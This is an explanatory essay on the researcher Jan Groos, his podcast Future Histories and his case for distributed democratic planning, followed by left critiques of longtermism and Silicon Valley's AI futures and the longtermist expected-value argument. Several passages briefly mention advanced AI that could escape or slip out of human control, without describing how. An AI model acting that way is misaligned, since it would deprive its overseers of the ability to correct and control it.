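# Jan Groos and the left critique of longtermism and Silicon Valley's AI futures

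## Jan Groos, his podcast and his case for democratic planning

Jan Groos is a German-speaking social researcher who hosts *Future Histories*, an interview podcast about political and economic futures. He works on democratic planning, which means making investment and production decisions through collective democratic procedures instead of leaving them to markets and private owners. He belongs to the part of the left that disagrees with Silicon Valley about what the future should look like and who gets to decide it. Other critics of Silicon Valley have singled out longtermism, a philosophical view with followers and donors in the technology industry, as an ideology of that industry's elite.

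Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority; strong versions make it the main one. It grew up largely within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Much longtermist work concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Many longtermists consider advanced AI a source of such risk. AI safety is research and policy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control, and many people who work on it are not longtermists. Ideology, in the critical sense that descends from Marx, is a set of beliefs that helps to justify a group's power, whatever its holders intend. Someone can therefore call longtermism an ideology in this sense without thinking that longtermists are lying.

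### The researcher and the podcast

Groos worked in art before he turned to social theory. He holds a diploma from the Academy of Fine Arts Vienna, and Globart Academy's *Jan Groos*, a speaker's biography from about 2019, lists his fields as film, art and research. By then he had been artistic director for one episode of a Viennese art and discourse series and had made another series with his sister Anna. He later held research fellowships in Berlin and New York. At Kiel University he worked on a publicly funded project called "Governing Algorithms" and, according to ZNetwork's *Jan Groos*, wrote his doctorate on "Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Algorithmic Governance". He is now an associated researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, according to HIIG's *Jan Groos, Dr*.

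In the doctorate's title, "algorithmic governance" means steering people and institutions with algorithms, and a "sociotechnical imaginary" is a shared picture of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. The science scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the second term. Officials and investors act on such pictures before anything in them exists. The term applies equally to a company's promise of abundance through AI and to the planned economy that Groos would like to see.

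Groos founded the Future Histories Lab, which produces the podcast *Future Histories*. The podcast was already running in 2019, and the listed themes of its first season are "Nach dem Menschen" (after the human), "Herrschaft 4.0" (roughly, domination 4.0) and "Homo Oeconomicus", the self-interested calculator of economics textbooks. By 25 October 2026 it had reached its fourth season and 196 episodes (Groos, *Future Histories*). A new conversation appears about every two weeks, usually runs for more than an hour, and comes with a long reading list. Some episodes are in German and others in English. The English ones also appear on a separate feed, Future Histories International, which held 47 episodes in November 2025.

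Groos treats the interviews as part of his research. In the summer of 2020, for instance, he released a two-part conversation with the American economist Daniel Saros, who had designed a socialist economy around an online catalogue. A year later, Groos used that conversation as one of the sources for his most detailed statement of his own position.

### A century of argument about calculation

In that statement, *Distributed Planned Economies in the Age of their Technical Feasibility*, Groos (2021) complains that the left has plenty of criticism of capitalism but few answers to the question "How do we do it then?" Any answer faces an old dispute. In 1919 Otto Neurath, drawing on the experience of war economies, proposed planning production directly in terms of natural resources and needs, without money. Ludwig von Mises replied a year later that rational planning needs prices for machines,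 land and materials, and that such prices arise only where private owners trade these things. Without them, he argued, a planner choosing between two ways of building a railway cannot tell which wastes less, so socialist planning would be "groping in the dark".

Oskar Lange and other socialist economists accepted the point about prices and tried to use it to defend socialism. They argued that a planning board could set the prices of capital goods, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up, and find the balance by trial and error. Groos and the sociologist Christoph Sorg write in their survey *Rethinking Economic Planning* (2024) that most economists of the 1940s came to think this workable.

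Planners still have to answer an objection Friedrich Hayek made in 1945. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is tacit. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a shopkeeper senses that customers are tiring of a product, but neither could write it all down for a ministry, and it would be out of date by the time it arrived. Prices remove the need for a planner to collect this knowledge. When a mine floods, the metal becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why.

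Lange's final argument, in 1967, was that the market was a pre-electronic calculating machine and that a computer would solve the same equations in seconds. Groos thinks this answers only half of Hayek's argument. A faster machine can handle more data, but it doesn't bring local, changing and partly unspoken knowledge into the system, which Hayek insisted required a decentralised mechanism.

### Why "feasible", and why "distributed"

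Groos wants to reopen the question of planning because he thinks only collective planning can counter climate change, and because digital networks offer new ways to coordinate where earlier planners failed. He reports the popular argument that Walmart and Amazon already plan internally, without markets, on the scale of national economies. But both companies buy, sell and borrow at market prices and can check their plans against them, which weakens the comparison. Groos uses it only as a sign that planning at scale is possible in general. He gives more weight to the work of Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, who argues that modern "feedback infrastructures" can match people who have problems with people who can solve them, using far richer signals than a price.

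Groos proposes what he calls a distributed planned economy, in which people state their needs on one common platform and the workers who meet those needs decide for themselves how to do so. He rejects the best-known modern blueprint for a planned economy, by Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell. In their model, workplaces report their needs and capacities to a central agency, which calculates options for the whole economy by linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited inputs. Citizens then vote on the options. Groos finds this deterministic because it assumes that tables of inputs and outputs can capture everything that matters. He also rejects market socialism because he thinks worker-owned firms that compete with one another would still have to grow and accumulate capital.

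Groos starts from Saros's "General Catalog", which lists every good and service on offer. Each person ranks the ones they want. When registration closes, the rankings determine how many production points go to each workers' council, the self-governing group that runs a workplace. Councils need these points to get access to means of production. "Councils of scientists" propose limits on emissions and resource use, the public votes on them, and the result sets the total number of points.

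Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people rank heat pumps, bicycles and electric scooters, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Sixty people put heat pumps first and bicycles second, forty do the reverse, and everyone puts scooters last. Heat pumps then score 60 × 3 + 40 × 2 = 260, bicycles 60 × 2 + 40 × 3 = 240, and scooters 100, for a total of 600. If the public has voted for a ceiling of 300 production points, every score is halved, and the three councils receive 130, 120 and 50 points.

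The plan changes at the next registration. Reviewers have complained that the bicycles break, and some mechanics have listed a repair service in the catalogue. The forty cyclists now rank repair first, heat pumps second and new bicycles third. The other sixty keep their first two choices and put repair third, so nobody ranks scooters any more. The scores are 260 for heat pumps, 160 for bicycles and 180 for repair. Voters have also lowered the ceiling to 240 points, so the councils receive 104, 64 and 72 points respectively. Heat pumps lose a fifth of their resources, although nobody wants them less, because the limit for the whole economy is lower.

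### Does this answer Hayek?

Groos argues that it largely does. Consumers contribute their knowledge through rankings and reviews. Producers don't have to send theirs to a centre, because they make the production decisions themselves. Anyone with a new idea can post it and win resources if others rank it highly, which gives the mechanics in the example something of the entrepreneur's role. ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil* makes a similar argument against Mises and Hayek, and proposes combining algorithms with protocols that let people bring their practical knowledge and values into production decisions.

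Economists in Hayek's tradition remain unconvinced. Kane (2017), in *Economic Flaws in Computerized Socialism*, argues that appeals to better technology "simply miss the point" of the Austrian critique. That seems right about Lange's computer, and Groos would agree. The objection needs more argument when applied to Saros, because his system does not require a computer to hold everyone's knowledge. The better Hayekian reply is that tacit knowledge is useful only when someone is free to act on it and stands to gain or lose. Councils in Saros's system face milder pressure. A council that disappoints its users gets fewer orders in the next round, but its members' pay does not depend on profit.

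Saros also keeps prices. People pay for goods with personal credits, which they cannot transfer and which expire once spent, and Groos grants that prices "continue to be an important source of information" in the model. The system abolishes profit and the sale of workplaces. Keeping prices is a larger concession to Hayek than the phrase "planned economy" suggests, and it makes the proposal more plausible.

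A harder problem is deciding how much each person's wishes should count. *Planned Economies* (2021), by a self-described market socialist, names scale and the choice of objectives as the two main obstacles to planning. Leaving production decisions to the councils eases the first but not the second, as the bicycle example shows. If a first place had earned 5 points instead of 3, the scooter makers' share in the first round would have fallen from a sixth to an eighth without anyone changing their mind. Somebody has to pick the scoring rule. Groos quotes the critic Jasper Bernes, who argues that "there is no avoiding a decision about which preferences to privilege", and answers that Saros's catalogue aims to register preferences directly, with no central plan for satisfying them. Bernes has the stronger argument here, because the decision is still made when the platform is designed, and that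 design would have to be under democratic control.

Innovation is another weak spot. In *Planning progress*, Rochowicz (2024) observes that planning models have mostly dealt with the static problem of allocating goods and services. The article appeared in a journal issue that Groos and Sorg introduced. Saros has written up a simulation of his point system, but no economy has used it.

Groos has his own objections to Saros's model. In its first phase people must work to earn credits, which he thinks carries the compulsion of wage labour into the society that is supposed to unlearn it. The bonuses for planned and modest consumption remind him of "nudging", in which economists design choices so that people behave as the economists think best. He thinks rankings suit bicycles better than schools, hospitals or care. He also objects that Saros barely discusses privacy, that the councils of scientists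 could gain considerable power, and that Saros does not explain how a society would reach this system. To explain the transition, Groos turns to the philosopher Eva von Redecker, who understands revolution as the slow spread of new ways of living that people already practise in the gaps of the old order. He wants a blueprint as well as these practices, because he thinks no majority will leave capitalism for a system nobody can describe.

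### *Creative Construction*

Groos and Sorg continue this programme in *Creative Construction* (2025), a book of essays and conversations that presents democratic planning as a cooperative way of dealing with several crises at once and as a structural alternative to market economies. Groos and Sorg do not back a single model, and the contributors set out rival blueprints, discuss housing, care and existing policy proposals as routes towards planning, and ask what the older debate left out, such as the work of looking after children. Groos's chapter, "Planning as an Art of Government", is part of a wider attempt to imagine a non-neoliberal "governmentality", Michel Foucault's word for the reasoning and techniques that some people use to guide the conduct of others.

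Brumaire published the two-volume German edition in 2026, and the editors discussed it in Hamburg that June with the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito, who wrote the foreword to the English edition. In its description of *Creative Construction Band I*, the publisher criticizes the left's "Bilderverbot", its old taboo on picturing the future in detail, and says the point is to plan together, which is different from having a plan. Because of this openness, a reader who wants to know which model the editors would defend against Hayek has to go back to the 2021 article. Groos and Sorg also acknowledge that the planning literature has paid too little attention to household work, to the planning experience of the global South, and to the movements that might bring about democratic planning.

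Groos objects to technology companies' private control, not to technology or long-term thinking. His preferred economy would depend on a platform that reaches everyone, and it would keep present production within ecological limits to protect people in the future. The researchers whom Groos and Sorg survey want planning to retire entire industries and move their resources elsewhere, which would take decades. In *Democratising the forces of reproduction*, the working paper behind his chapter in the book, Schaupp argues that AI-based planning tools could serve as a "sensing-apparatus" that reconnects production with its social and ecological basis. As an alternative to private control, Morozov, whose work Groos draws on, wants to "socialize the means of feedback production" by putting the systems that collect and interpret people's signals into common ownership. Groos also worries that economists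 or scientists who design a public platform could end up steering everyone else.

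## What Future Histories says about longtermism and technology companies' futures

Groos does not seem to have devoted an episode to longtermism. A search of about 120 of the podcast's 196 episode titles and the notes to about 35 episodes, in German and English, found no mention of longtermism, effective altruism, existential risk or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. It also found no mention of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped make human extinction an academic subject. The other episodes may mention them, and guests may have raised any of these subjects even in episodes whose notes don't mention them.

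Future Histories does cover related subjects. Future Histories (2021) lists an early interview with Julia Grillmayr on transhumanism, posthumanism and compost. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Posthumanist theorists, by contrast, usually want humans to stop seeing themselves as masters of other living things. "Compost" is the theorist Donna Haraway's image for a life mixed up with other species. The keywords for a December 2020 interview include Elon Musk. Two weeks earlier, according to Future Histories (2021), the reading list for another guest included the investor Peter Thiel and two anti-democratic writers, Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin. In October 2026 Groos linked to a news report on the stock market flotation of the AI company Anthropic.

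A link shows that a subject came up, but not what anyone thought of it. The guests' own books and articles are a better guide to their arguments, although some guests may have changed their minds before the interview. Groos's opinions are harder to find, because he mostly asks the questions. In a first-person introduction he calls the design theorist Benjamin Bratton "one of the most interesting thinkers of our time". Bratton wants humanity to plan and rebuild the Earth's surface deliberately, so the praise shows that Groos is open to technology on a very large scale. The notes to another episode list *The Social Dilemma*, a film in which former technology insiders warn about social media, with the comment "keine Empfehlung" (not a recommendation). Neither remark states a view of longtermism.

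### The Californian Ideology

"The Californian Ideology", published in the mid-1990s by the media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, appears in the podcast's reading lists from the first season to the fourth. Barbrook was also a guest in the first season. He and Cameron wanted to explain why former hippies and free-market conservatives had come to agree about the internet. The counterculture of the 1960s had hoped that new media would let people speak to one another without governments or broadcasters in between, while the New Right hoped for a perfect electronic marketplace. People in Silicon Valley didn't have to choose between these hopes, because they believed the network would fulfill both as long as the state didn't interfere.

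Barbrook and Cameron then dispute the history behind this belief. The American government paid for much of early computing and for the network that became the internet, and military orders helped to build California's electronics industry. Hobbyists also contributed by sharing their work for free. This history matters because, if entrepreneurs had done it all alone, the public would have no special claim to a say in what happens next. Barbrook and Cameron also ask who is missing from the promised future, and compare the advocates of digital freedom to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty and owned slaves. They mock the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, for dreaming of escape from the human body while their poorer neighbours lacked much more basic things. As an alternative, they propose combining public investment with private business and do-it-yourself culture, and point to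 Minitel, the network that the French state had brought into millions of homes in the 1980s.

The history is sound, but the label does not fit everything that has come out of California since. Moira Weigel, the guest in November 2020, studies an industry that seeks out the state. Introducing her episode, Groos describes a "liaison between technology and nationalism" and calls the doctoral dissertation of Alex Karp "a surprisingly revealing document". Karp runs Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to armies and intelligence agencies. Many longtermists also fit the label badly, because they want governments to regulate or halt the development of AI and so do not believe that technology brings freedom if left alone. A critic who calls them Californian ideologues needs more evidence than the fact that their donors are based in California.

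Barbrook's book *Imaginary Futures* (2007), which gave his episode its title, applies the argument to AI. He starts from the New York World's Fair of 1964, where companies presented rockets, nuclear power and computers as gifts to the consumer and didn't mention that their development had been funded for missiles, bombs and war planning. Forty years later, companies were still promising him the thinking machines he had heard about as a boy. Barbrook concluded that the promise of a future can be useful even if that future never arrives, because it persuades people to accept what its promoters are doing now. AI systems can now do much of what the exhibitors promised, so the part of his argument about the future never arriving no longer holds. It is still worth asking which present uses a promise hides, whether or not the technology works.

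Adrian Daub, a literary scholar at Stanford, appeared on *Future Histories* in December 2020. His book *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020) traces the technology industry's ideas to older writers whom the industry has simplified. "Disruption", for instance, owes a good deal to Joseph Schumpeter's account of capitalism as "creative destruction", but Schumpeter thought this process would end in socialism, which is not what founders have in mind. Daub argues that if a company can present its business as unprecedented, it can also present existing labour law as out of date.

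### Promises, warnings and prototypes

The episode closest to the current dispute about AI appeared on 30 August 2026. In it, Groos spoke with Sascha Dickel and Marc Mölders, sociologists at Mainz, about "futures of society", the theme of that year's German sociology congress. The reading list includes "The Californian Ideology", Mark Zuckerberg's essay "The Future is for Everyone", and a remark by OpenAI head Sam Altman on the destructive power of AI.

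It also includes the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a "present future", which is the future as people picture it now, and a "future present", which is what will actually be the case when the time comes. Nobody can observe a future present in advance, but present futures have immediate effects because people invest, legislate and protest based on them. Zuckerberg's promise, Altman's warning and Groos's planned economy are all present futures.

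Dickel's own work examines how some present futures prevail over others. *Prototyping Society* (2019) argues that societies increasingly meet the future through prototypes, unfinished objects that make a possible technology seem to half exist already. Suppose a company shows a driverless taxi on a closed track. Spectators start to ask when it will reach their city, and fewer ask whether people there want it. In "The Logic of Digital Utopianism" (2017), Dickel and Jan-Felix Schrape add that visions of the web and of 3D printing spread because they are simple enough for people in very different fields to use. In the same vision, an investor can see profit and an activist can see power for ordinary people.

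Warnings may spread in the same way. Groos links to Altman's remark without quoting it, and the notes don't show whether he or his guests took it as a confession, an advertisement or an honest fear. On Dickel and Schrape's account, talk of destruction could attract investors, since a machine that can do great harm must be powerful. Even if it does, sociologists of expectation can explain only why the warning spreads, and finding out whether AI could escape human control still requires studying AI.

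The Zuckerberg entry is more pointed. Groos files a reply to the essay under a lack of "Kollektivität" (collectivity) and "AI individualism", though it is unclear whether the criticism is his own, a guest's or the reply's. The reply's title is an objection that the future is not just for individuals. The other links on the list give the criticism some support. They cover protests against American data centres, Tesla's factory in Brandenburg and the region's groundwater, and Europe's dependence on American AI infrastructure. A person with an excellent AI assistant still cannot decide alone where a data centre goes or who gets the water. In 2021, Dickel and Katharina Block had already discussed on Future Histories whether society might need guiding ideas other than the autonomous subject.

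### White on democracy's need for a future

Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, was the guest two weeks before Dickel and Mölders. His book *In the Long Run* (2024) comes closer to rivaling longtermism than anything else on the reading lists, because White also wants politics to take the long term seriously. But he asks what people must believe about the future to govern themselves, while longtermists ask how present choices affect the value of the long-run future.

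White argues that the losers of an election accept the result partly because they can try again, and that voters put up with mistakes because a later government can correct them. Both attitudes depend on a future long and open enough for another attempt. He thinks climate breakdown, pandemics and the threat of war undermine this confidence. If the next few years decide everything, every election is the last chance, and losing it becomes intolerable. Leaders can then claim that there is no time for debate. White had studied a case of this in "Emergency Europe" (2015), on how European officials justified unusual measures in the euro crisis by appealing to necessity. His notes on the podcast include the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the feeling of having run out of time.

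White also worries about who gets to describe the future. During the Cold War, planners worked out scenarios in secret, and citizens had to trust calculations they could not see. Forecasts are useful, but they favour people with data and training, whereas anyone who thinks the present is unjust can propose a political programme. White's remedy is long-term commitment through organisations such as parties, which let people stay together after a defeat and pursue aims they may not live to see.

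This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks AI will slip out of human control within a few years, because White expects democracy to suffer when people face a short deadline and an irreversible loss. But the deadline might be real, and White's argument gives no reason to think otherwise. It also offers a democratic reason to care about existential risk, since no later election could correct a permanent loss of control. William MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism, has a similar fear of "lock-in", in which one set of values prevails permanently. He and White differ over who should act on that fear, and White's answer is a public that organises itself. The climate movement faces the same difficulty, and Groos's notes on White cover Extinction Rebellion, tipping points and the claim that it is already "too late".

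### Halpern and Rikap on knowledge and its owners

Orit Halpern, a historian of technology at TU Dresden, spoke with Groos in July 2026 about knowledge, data and democracy. In *The Smartness Mandate* (2023), she and Robert Mitchell examine the demand that cities, power grids and companies constantly collect data and adjust themselves automatically. The demand rests on the belief that the world has become too complex for anyone to plan. Its goal is resilience, a term the ecologist C. S. Holling used in the 1970s for a system's ability to absorb shocks and keep working. Once managers adopt this goal, they no longer see crises as something to prevent. Each flood or crash supplies new data, which justifies more sensors, and managers stop asking what ought to change.

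Halpern's reading list also includes Hayek, whose objection to planning Groos tries to answer. In "The Future Will Not Be Calculated" (2022), she connects him to the history of AI. Hayek's book on the brain, *The Sensory Order* (1952), describes the mind as a network that learns from its surroundings without a central observer. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron in the late 1950s, cited the book. The market and the neural network thus both rest on the idea that scattered signals can add up to decisions no single person could have reasoned out. Halpern fears that people who accept this idea will trust the network more than public argument.

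That is awkward for Groos because his distributed planned economy also collects scattered signals on a platform and uses them to allocate resources, so it could invite the same deference. He can reply that people in his model vote on the overall limits and argue about the rules. This reply works only if people actually do that, rather than click through their rankings and leave the rest to the software.

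Cecilia Rikap, an economist who appeared on *Future Histories* in 2025, asks who profits from such networks. She uses the term "intellectual monopoly" for control over knowledge that others need, as distinct from an ordinary monopolist's control over the sale of a product. Companies hold this control through patents, secrecy, exclusive data and an understanding of how the pieces of knowledge fit together. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), Rikap argues that the leading companies do not produce most of this knowledge alone but draw it from universities, smaller firms and unpaid programmers. Her studies of publications and patents show that technology giants write papers with a great many universities but share very few patents with them.

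Cloud computing extends this power beyond what a company owns. For example, a start-up that trains a model to read X-rays might rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It pays rent from the first day and builds its product around the provider's tools, which makes leaving expensive. If the start-up succeeds, the provider collects more rent as sales grow and learns which uses of AI are worth copying or buying. The provider loses nothing if the start-up fails. Rikap concludes that a few corporations already plan much of the research and production carried out by nominally independent firms. Her account gives Groos a better example than Walmart because it shows private planning that reaches across company boundaries.

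Competition among AI developers is evidence against the strongest version of Rikap's thesis. Rivals have repeatedly caught up with the leading models, and some publish theirs for anyone to run. Rikap can answer that most rivals still need the same few suppliers of chips and computing power. In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), which Groos cites in the notes to a later episode, Rikap and four co-authors propose a public alternative at each layer, from data centres to search engines and large AI models, under institutions in which both states and civil society would be represented. Public ownership would change who sets the aims of AI research, but it would not by itself make a powerful system easier to control.

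### Climate breakdown and extinction by AI

The catastrophe Groos and his guests discuss at length is climate breakdown. Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, came on to discuss "overshoot", the subject of his 2024 book with Wim Carton. Holding warming to 1.5 degrees would have forced owners to close oil fields, pipelines and power stations long before these had paid for themselves. Governments and modellers turned instead to scenarios in which temperatures pass the limit and come down later, once people have removed the carbon from the air. Malm and Carton think this promise, a sociotechnical imaginary that came from outside Silicon Valley, protects today's investments by relying on machines that may never exist at the necessary scale.

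Other guests start from the assumption that prevention has partly failed. Groos's introduction of the activist Tadzio Müller covers the failure of the climate movement and "solidarisches Preppen" (solidarity prepping), in which neighbours prepare for collapse together instead of filling private bunkers. The philosopher Jacob Blumenfeld uses "climate barbarism" for a kind of adaptation that protects some people by abandoning others, and he wants the left to think about managing decline. In July 2026, the Hamburg sociologist Christine Hentschel told Groos how Europeans' images of catastrophe are changing. In its summary of the conversation, the research centre Futures of Sustainability (2026) describes a shift from "a more distant specter" to "an approaching reality" that people must prepare for now.

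Longtermists usually rank these dangers differently. The philosopher Toby Ord's considered guess in *The Precipice* (2020) was that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. Ord accepts that climate change could kill and displace enormous numbers of people, but he would not call it existential if survivors rebuilt. Malm's case for action never depended on extinction, so he and Ord could agree on every temperature forecast and still disagree about which danger should get additional funding.

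The two dangers also call for different politics. Climate breakdown is already under way, scientists can measure it, and it hits poor people first, so the left can ask who caused it and who should pay. Extinction would spare nobody and leave no aftermath in which Müller's neighbours could share their supplies, so only prevention would help. The evidence for extinction by AI is also weaker, because no AI has come close to wiping out humanity and forecasters have to infer how future systems will behave from present ones. But the lack of precedent is a poor reason for comfort, as the left's own Günther Anders pointed out. Anders, whose ideas appear in the notes on Hentschel and again in October 2026, argued after Hiroshima that people can now build things whose effects they cannot imagine. He called the result "apocalypse blindness". The podcast's notes apply the idea to the climate, but Anders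 developed it in response to a weapon that could end human life.

One guest, the Canadian media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford, has engaged more with AI. In Future Histories' *Nick Dyer-Witheford on Biocommunism* (2022), he speaks of a communism that emerges from "the catastrophes capital now inflicts" on life. The episode's reading list includes *Inhuman Power* (2019), which he wrote with Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff and which takes the possibility of AGI seriously. Marxists have traditionally held that capital needs human workers because only their labour creates value. The three reply that a machine with general human abilities might replace these workers, and capitalism could then continue without needing people. Much AI safety research is about systems that escape their owners' control, but in the future *Inhuman Power* describes, most of humanity would become superfluous even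 if the machines obeyed their owners perfectly.

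## The argument that longtermism is an ideology, and the answers to it

Other critics on the left attack longtermism directly, as an ideology of the technology industry. Many of them pass quickly over longtermists' own argument, which deserves a closer look because it needs fewer strange assumptions than people often think.

### The longtermist case

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) discuss the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses. They argue that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefit comes in the far future, meaning from about a hundred years on. They claim that people can do many times more good for those who come later, not that helping people now does little good.

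The argument relies on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, a critical essay from Karlsruhe, retells an example that Nick Bostrom gave in 2013. If the Earth can still support 10¹⁶ future human lives, even if nobody settles space or creates digital minds, then lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation. That is 100 million lives, a hundred times as many as saving a million people for certain.

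Greaves and MacAskill compare two ways to spend $1 billion. Insecticide-treated bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $1 billion saves 250,000 people. They estimate that the same sum, spent well on AI safety, could lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. In their smallest scenario, humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, which gives 10,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 10¹⁴ lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gets the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years. Spending the money on AI safety would then save a billion lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the bednets. The bednets would save more only if the AI spending lowered the risk by less than 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill also describe a Milky Way full of digital minds, with 10⁴⁵ lives,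 but their argument doesn't depend on that scenario.

These sums count people who would never be born as lives lost, and anyone who thinks a missing birth harms nobody will object. Greaves and MacAskill add up everyone's welfare, as total utilitarians do, but they argue that the conclusion also holds on many other moral views, including those that don't judge acts by their outcomes alone. They concede that their argument may need one controversial assumption, about how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

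### Schnetker's comparison with Weber

The German social scientist Max Franz Johann Schnetker presented a sociological case against longtermism on 30 December 2024 at the yearly congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a hackers' association. His talk was titled "Longtermismus – der 'Geist' des digitalen Kapitalismus" (longtermism, the "spirit" of digital capitalism), according to the congress programme, CCC's *38C3*.

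Schnetker argues that longtermist morality suits what digital companies already want to do. He says it turns their business goals into a kind of metaphysics, in which building AI leads towards a "computer heaven", and gives individuals an ethic that spurs them to achieve more, as Max Weber said Protestantism once did. He also argues that ideologies of individual achievement can turn fascist, and he sees this happening in Musk's and Thiel's support for Donald Trump.

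The argument builds on Schnetker's earlier book *Transhumanistische Mythologie*, in which he claims that transhumanists use technological metaphors to talk about society. His main example is Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Schnetker reads the hope for a superintelligence as a political wish to end the conflict between individual and collective by dissolving the individual. He counts people who warn about AI as part of the same milieu, because they disagree with transhumanists on a few points but don't challenge the rest of the picture.

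Longtermism does suit business interests in some respects. A longtermist who expects AI to settle humanity's fate may well consider AI companies the most important organisations in the world and a data centre's water use minor. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of existential risk lets venture capitalists present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review in The New Republic, says MacAskill also wants faster economic growth and technological progress.

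But longtermism's implications for how fast to build AI are unwelcome to companies. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" first argues that every second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, an idea investors might like. He then concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and extinction would forfeit that entire future. By his estimate, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, which no company could justify to its shareholders.

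Schnetker has a better example in Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped found two institutes that study existential risk. In 2021 Tallinn led the first large investment round in Anthropic. People who feared AI funded more AI development because they thought careful developers should lead the field. They may be right, but their theory is also a very convenient justification for anyone who wants to start an AI company.

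The announcement of Schnetker's talk went further, calling longtermism the official corporate policy of OpenAI and naming Musk and Altman as professed longtermists. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises AGI that benefits all of humanity and has a passage on long-term safety, but it doesn't mention longtermism or rank future people above present ones. Altman has called effective altruism a deeply flawed movement, and two of the directors who voted to remove him in November 2023 had ties to it. Schnetker lectured on the subject again six months later, and the University of Erfurt's announcement, *Longermism* (2025), claimed only that longtermist "ideologemes" (fragments of an ideology) underpin the policy of companies such as OpenAI. This narrower claim is easier to defend but proves less, since people cared about humanity's distant future long before anyone called it longtermism.

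Musk is a better example, since in 2022 he called MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy". But he has since founded his own AI company and joined the race that Bostrom's arithmetic implies people should slow down. Schnetker could reply that this is how an ideology works, because powerful people take the parts that flatter them and ignore the rest. That reply is fair, but it implies that longtermism is one of Musk's excuses rather than the source of what he does.

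Weber himself argued, in 1904 and 1905, that Calvinists worked hard out of anxiety about salvation. They believed that God had already decided whom to save. They couldn't change the decision, so they looked for signs of it, and came to treat steady success at work as one. They spent little of what they earned and reinvested the rest, which suited early capitalism, although nobody had designed the doctrine for that purpose. Some of this carries over to effective altruists, who treat the choice of a career as a moral problem. Some have taken highly paid jobs to give more away. Someone who thinks that an hour's work saves thousands of lives in expectation will also find it hard to stop working.

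Weber's Calvinist, though, works to calm a doubt about a fate that is already fixed, while a longtermist works because she thinks the outcome still depends on her work. Schnetker would also need evidence that longtermists work harder than colleagues who want money or enjoy the problems. Weber's thesis, too, has been challenged by another possible explanation. In 2009 the economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that higher literacy could account for the economic lead of Protestants in nineteenth-century Prussia, without a special work ethic.

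The step from achievement to fascism is the weakest part of the argument. It might happen if people who take success as proof of merit start to think that the successful should rule and that elections get in their way. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, whose book *AI and the New Fascism* (2025) won a German political book prize, also studies AI's links with authoritarian politics, according to re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*.

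But some of Trump's best-known supporters in Silicon Valley openly oppose longtermist concerns. Thiel argued in lectures in 2025 that the Antichrist could come to power by stirring up fear of existential risk. The investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the enemy's ideas in a 2023 manifesto. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) attributes the politics of Thiel, Musk and Andreessen to their belief that they have superior judgement and can see through conventional thought. That belief does not require any theory about future generations.

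### TESCREAL and the transhumanist past

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, looks at where the doctrine came from. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group seven outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL. The first two are transhumanism and Extropianism, its libertarian Californian branch. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform the world, and cosmists want to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism.

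Torres told Midlane, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that nearly all the major AI companies came out of this movement, and that its members' power matters more than their number. Torres also ties the whole group to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, supported eugenics. Bostrom once listed "dysgenic pressures" among possible existential risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children.

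Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, adds documents to this history and calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In 2002, the transhumanist James Hughes advised his allies to win public support by dropping their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and talking about safety and fair access. Gleiberman thinks warnings about AI continue this strategy, with transhumanists admitting the dangers themselves to protect the project from harsher critics. She calls this technique inoculation.

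The history is largely right. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2002 he defined existential risk partly by the loss of a posthuman future. Gleiberman's explanation is harder to accept, because under it both enthusiasm for AI and fear of AI count as promoting it. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI research altogether, and it's hard to see what a sincere opponent of AI would do differently.

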